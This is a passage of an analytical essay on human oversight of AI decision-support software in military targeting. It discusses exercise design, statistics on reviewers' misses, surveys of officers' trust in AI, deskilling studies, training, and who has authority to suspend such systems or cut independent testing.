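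An average can hide late orders. If seven orders to stop an attack took four minutes each and three took 11, the average would be 6.1 minutes, well inside the limit, but three of the attacks would already have happened.

Even a perfect score on 20 protected sites is limited evidence. A staff that misses 14 percent of such sites would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. To be 95 percent confident that the staff miss fewer than 5 percent, the organisers need 59 sites without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Three such exercises would supply 60. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful if one bad map could cause several.

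Staff probably also perform better in the exercise than they would in real operations. People searching images tend to miss things that appear rarely, but one nomination in ten on the first day is a protected site. Organisers could get a more realistic result by spreading the planted cases over several weeks of routine training.

After this result, the commander should repeat the exercise with 400 nominations, which allows eight minutes for each. The highest number of nominations at which the staff pass can then serve as the daily cap. Lowering the pass mark to suit the wartime tempo would only hide the staff's mistake in approving eight schools and clinics.

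### What officers say about trust

Asking officers whether they trust a system is cheaper than running an exercise. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. *Trust but Verify*, his summary of the work published by the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses. He warns that the sample does not represent the US military, though its future generals and admirals will come from these colleges.

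Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

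Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. Officers trusted regulated technology more, and about equally whether the regulation was international (0.67) or American (0.66). Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference.

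The officers' average rating was above 0.5, the neutral point on Lushenko's scale, even for fully autonomous systems, so they leaned towards trust. "Conditional trust" describes these results better than the scepticism Lushenko emphasises. Before rating the technology, the officers also learned how many civilians it had killed, which nobody in a headquarters can know before an attack.

The 2026 paper presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, while the Modern War Institute article applies it to the battlefield. The scenarios concern a technology that troops use for tasks such as strikes and relaying messages, so they fit the battlefield better. Lushenko argues that the attitudes probably apply at every level of war, but he accepts that other researchers may want to test this with strategic scenarios.

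In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 American university students training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This should worry any army that expects younger officers to judge AI better because they grew up with computers.

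Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports another experiment at the two war colleges that measured support as well as trust. Groups of officers received different scenarios. Compared with a baseline group, trust in strategic decisions was 18.8 percent lower under machine supervision and 10.5 percent lower under human supervision. Support for tactical decisions under machine supervision was about 6.5 percent higher than the baseline, and officers supported this use more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they dislike. They may also have thought that the United States needs such weapons, however unreliable, because its enemies will have them.

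### What officers do

An officer who reports distrusting a system on a survey may still approve nearly every target it nominates on a busy night, so researchers have to watch people make decisions, as in the Australian simulations mentioned earlier. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in which 81 trainee officers controlled a simulated remote weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, and could click a mouse to shoot the stranger. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of an image-recognition program and were sometimes wrong.

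As noted earlier, the labels had no detectable effect on the trainees' choices. In one set of clips, however, trainees did much worse when the stranger carried a camera, and the correct choice was not to shoot, than when he carried a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that in the clearer footage trainees chose correctly about 93 percent of the time with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce these errors, so a test of the labels' accuracy alone would not have revealed this failure of the trainees and the system working together.

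Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The trainees could see the stranger directly, whereas an analyst who reads a program's summary of intercepted messages may have no other information.

The design of the screen also matters, since explanations made the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* less averse to the algorithm's advice. A headquarters could test two versions of its screen in the exercise to see which helps reviewers catch more protected sites. It could also ask reviewers beforehand how much they trust the program, and compare their answers with the number of its errors they accept.

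### Losing skills by not using them

Reviewers who pass this year may fail in three years if the software has taken over most of the judging. Dobos and colleagues describe a fear of "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The argument is that good ethical decisions take practice in noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it and acting on the conclusion, so people who leave these steps to a machine will gradually get worse at them. This is plausible, but Dobos and colleagues do not measure the decline, which would require following the same officers for years.

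Studies in aviation and medicine have measured how well people perform without the automation they normally use. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely did so, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres whose doctors had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found such growths fell from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

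Reviewing a target is more like the pilots' mental tasks than like steering, which is a reason for concern. The size of the medical effect does not carry over to targeting, because the tasks and the software differ. The problem may be worse in targeting. Doctors can check many of their findings in a laboratory, but a targeting staff may never learn that it was wrong. The doctors had also learned to examine patients before they had AI, whereas a new analyst may start with the program and never acquire the skill.

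A headquarters can check whether reviewers are losing skill by giving each one 20 nominations a month to assess without the software. One reviewer's drop from 16 correct in January to 12 in July could be chance, but a combined drop across six reviewers from 96 of 120 to 72 of 120 probably isn't, provided the cases are equally hard. The practice should also slow the decline.

### What officers learn about AI

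In *Trusting AI*, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) argue that almost everyone in the US Army will need some knowledge of AI and data. They write that when the United States built the atomic bomb, the expertise was inside the defence establishment, but most AI expertise is in companies and universities. The army therefore has to teach officers about products that outsiders design and keep changing.

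Military colleges already teach parts of the subject. Almost half of the Australian trainees had taken a university course in military ethics, and the US Army's staff college has had students plan with AI agents. Lushenko wants officers' education to cover the merits and limits of AI, including its use in nuclear command and control. In his 2023 experiment, more educated officers trusted AI less. But lowering trust is not a sensible aim for a course, because rejecting good advice can also get people killed. At West Point, a stronger background in AI did not predict fewer errors.

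Teaching officers how a neural network works is a poor substitute for having them practise on cases where the system they will use fails. CSET recommends thorough training for all operators, official examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and repeated certification of whole units by armed forces. Certifying units addresses a gap that individual courses leave, because six qualified reviewers can still fail as a group if nobody relays their objections.

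Commanders need the training as much as operators do. A commander who sets a pace of 800 nominations a day should take part in the exercise and see which sites the staff approved as a result.

### Decisions before and after the strike

The reviewers in the exercise depend on choices other people made long before. Lushenko quotes Britain's Ministry of Defence, which says human control "must always be considered across a system's full lifecycle". In the warehouse case, a designer decided that the casualty estimator would leave out people in cellars by default, and a buyer accepted this. A tester could have put a family in the cellar of a simulated building and noticed that the estimate didn't change. Later, someone has to decide whether to install each update and when to withdraw the program. All these people exercise agency, and they usually have much more time to think than the officer who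 approves a strike.

Early choices determine what the later reviewer is able to notice and change, but the reviewer still has to examine the case. Careful design cannot make up for a hurried approval, because the designer did not know about this warehouse or the families in it. A supplier or a ministry can abuse the argument for careful design by claiming otherwise.

Wood and colleagues add that people can rarely judge whether using a system is permissible from the system alone, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. A headquarters that has passed a test with a program in open desert should therefore test again before using it in a city.

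### Who may stop the system

CSET wants commanders to decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use decision support software. A commander could then switch off a program that fails in an exercise. CSET also proposes a responsible AI officer in each unit to document the system's flaws and users' mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority. That officer should have the power to suspend the software until the commander reviews the failure, because a report may take weeks to reach someone who can act on it.

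The same officer should treat an update as a new system until tests show otherwise. Technicians can first run the old and new versions on several thousand saved cases, which takes no reviewers' time. If the outputs differ on cases that matter, or if the screen has changed, the staff should repeat the exercise with fresh nominations and keep using the old version until they pass. If new models arrive every month or so, as the Pentagon's 2026 strategy envisages, the headquarters may have to skip some.

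The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office issued the 2024 manual on AI, oversees realistic testing from outside the chain of command. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he justified the cut by saying the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. Former senior defence officials replied that the cuts might speed up delivery but could remove a critical independent check.

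Congress's auditors have since found evidence for the critics' concern. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), they concluded that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of oversight and that some remaining staff now cover kinds of warfare they do not know well. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast acquisition track. Its staff warned that the armed services could use this track to avoid legally required tests. The auditors' report, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), attributes the shorter oversight list to several factors, not only the cuts. It also raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes.

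People in a headquarters have strong incentives to keep using a system. When it is suspended, they see the number of targets drop but cannot see the mistakes the suspension prevents. A commander who reports a failed test may look less capable than one who never ran the test. The supplier wants to keep its contract, and officials who promised fast adoption do not want a delay.

Dependence on the software may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. A headquarters that has cut its staff because the program does most of the work cannot simply return to the old method when the program fails. If each target takes 45 minutes by hand, the six reviewers could handle 72 a day in their combined 54 hours. The commander should know this number before the war, practise working at that pace, and write it into the plan as the number of targets the headquarters will review each day if the program has to be switched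 off.
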